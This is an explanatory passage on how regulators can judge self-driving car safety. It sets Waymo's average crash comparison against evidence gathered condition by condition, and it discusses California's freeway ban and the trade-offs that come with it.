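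That test covers situations in which people crash. A learned system may fail in situations that people find easy, such as a ramp closed with signs and cones, and any collection of human crashes will contain few of those.

Engineers can divide driving conditions endlessly, so a safety argument made condition by condition eventually runs out of data. Waymo had three collisions with cyclists among the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Its rate of these collisions was 19% higher than the human rate, but the 95% interval ran from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. There would be no data at all for rain at night on hills. If regulators demanded road statistics for each combination, no company could satisfy them. Regulators have to choose conditions in which a failure could be severe and accept evidence from tests.

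The two positions are less opposed than they look. The average is a good reason to let Waymo's cars keep driving on the surface streets where it was measured, but it gives little guidance on whether they should drive on freeways, in snow or past a school bus after a planner update. A regulator can also restrict driving in one condition and keep most of the benefit. Waymo accepts part of this argument. It says that its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough, and that it uses a safety case to decide this before each release.

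California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged Waymo's cars by driving condition when it banned them from freeways but let them keep driving on surface streets. According to CBS News, the department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban may also lead to some injuries, because some of the trips will move to human drivers, who also crash on freeways. Waymo's published comparison doesn't report a separate crash rate for freeways, so it can't show whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes.
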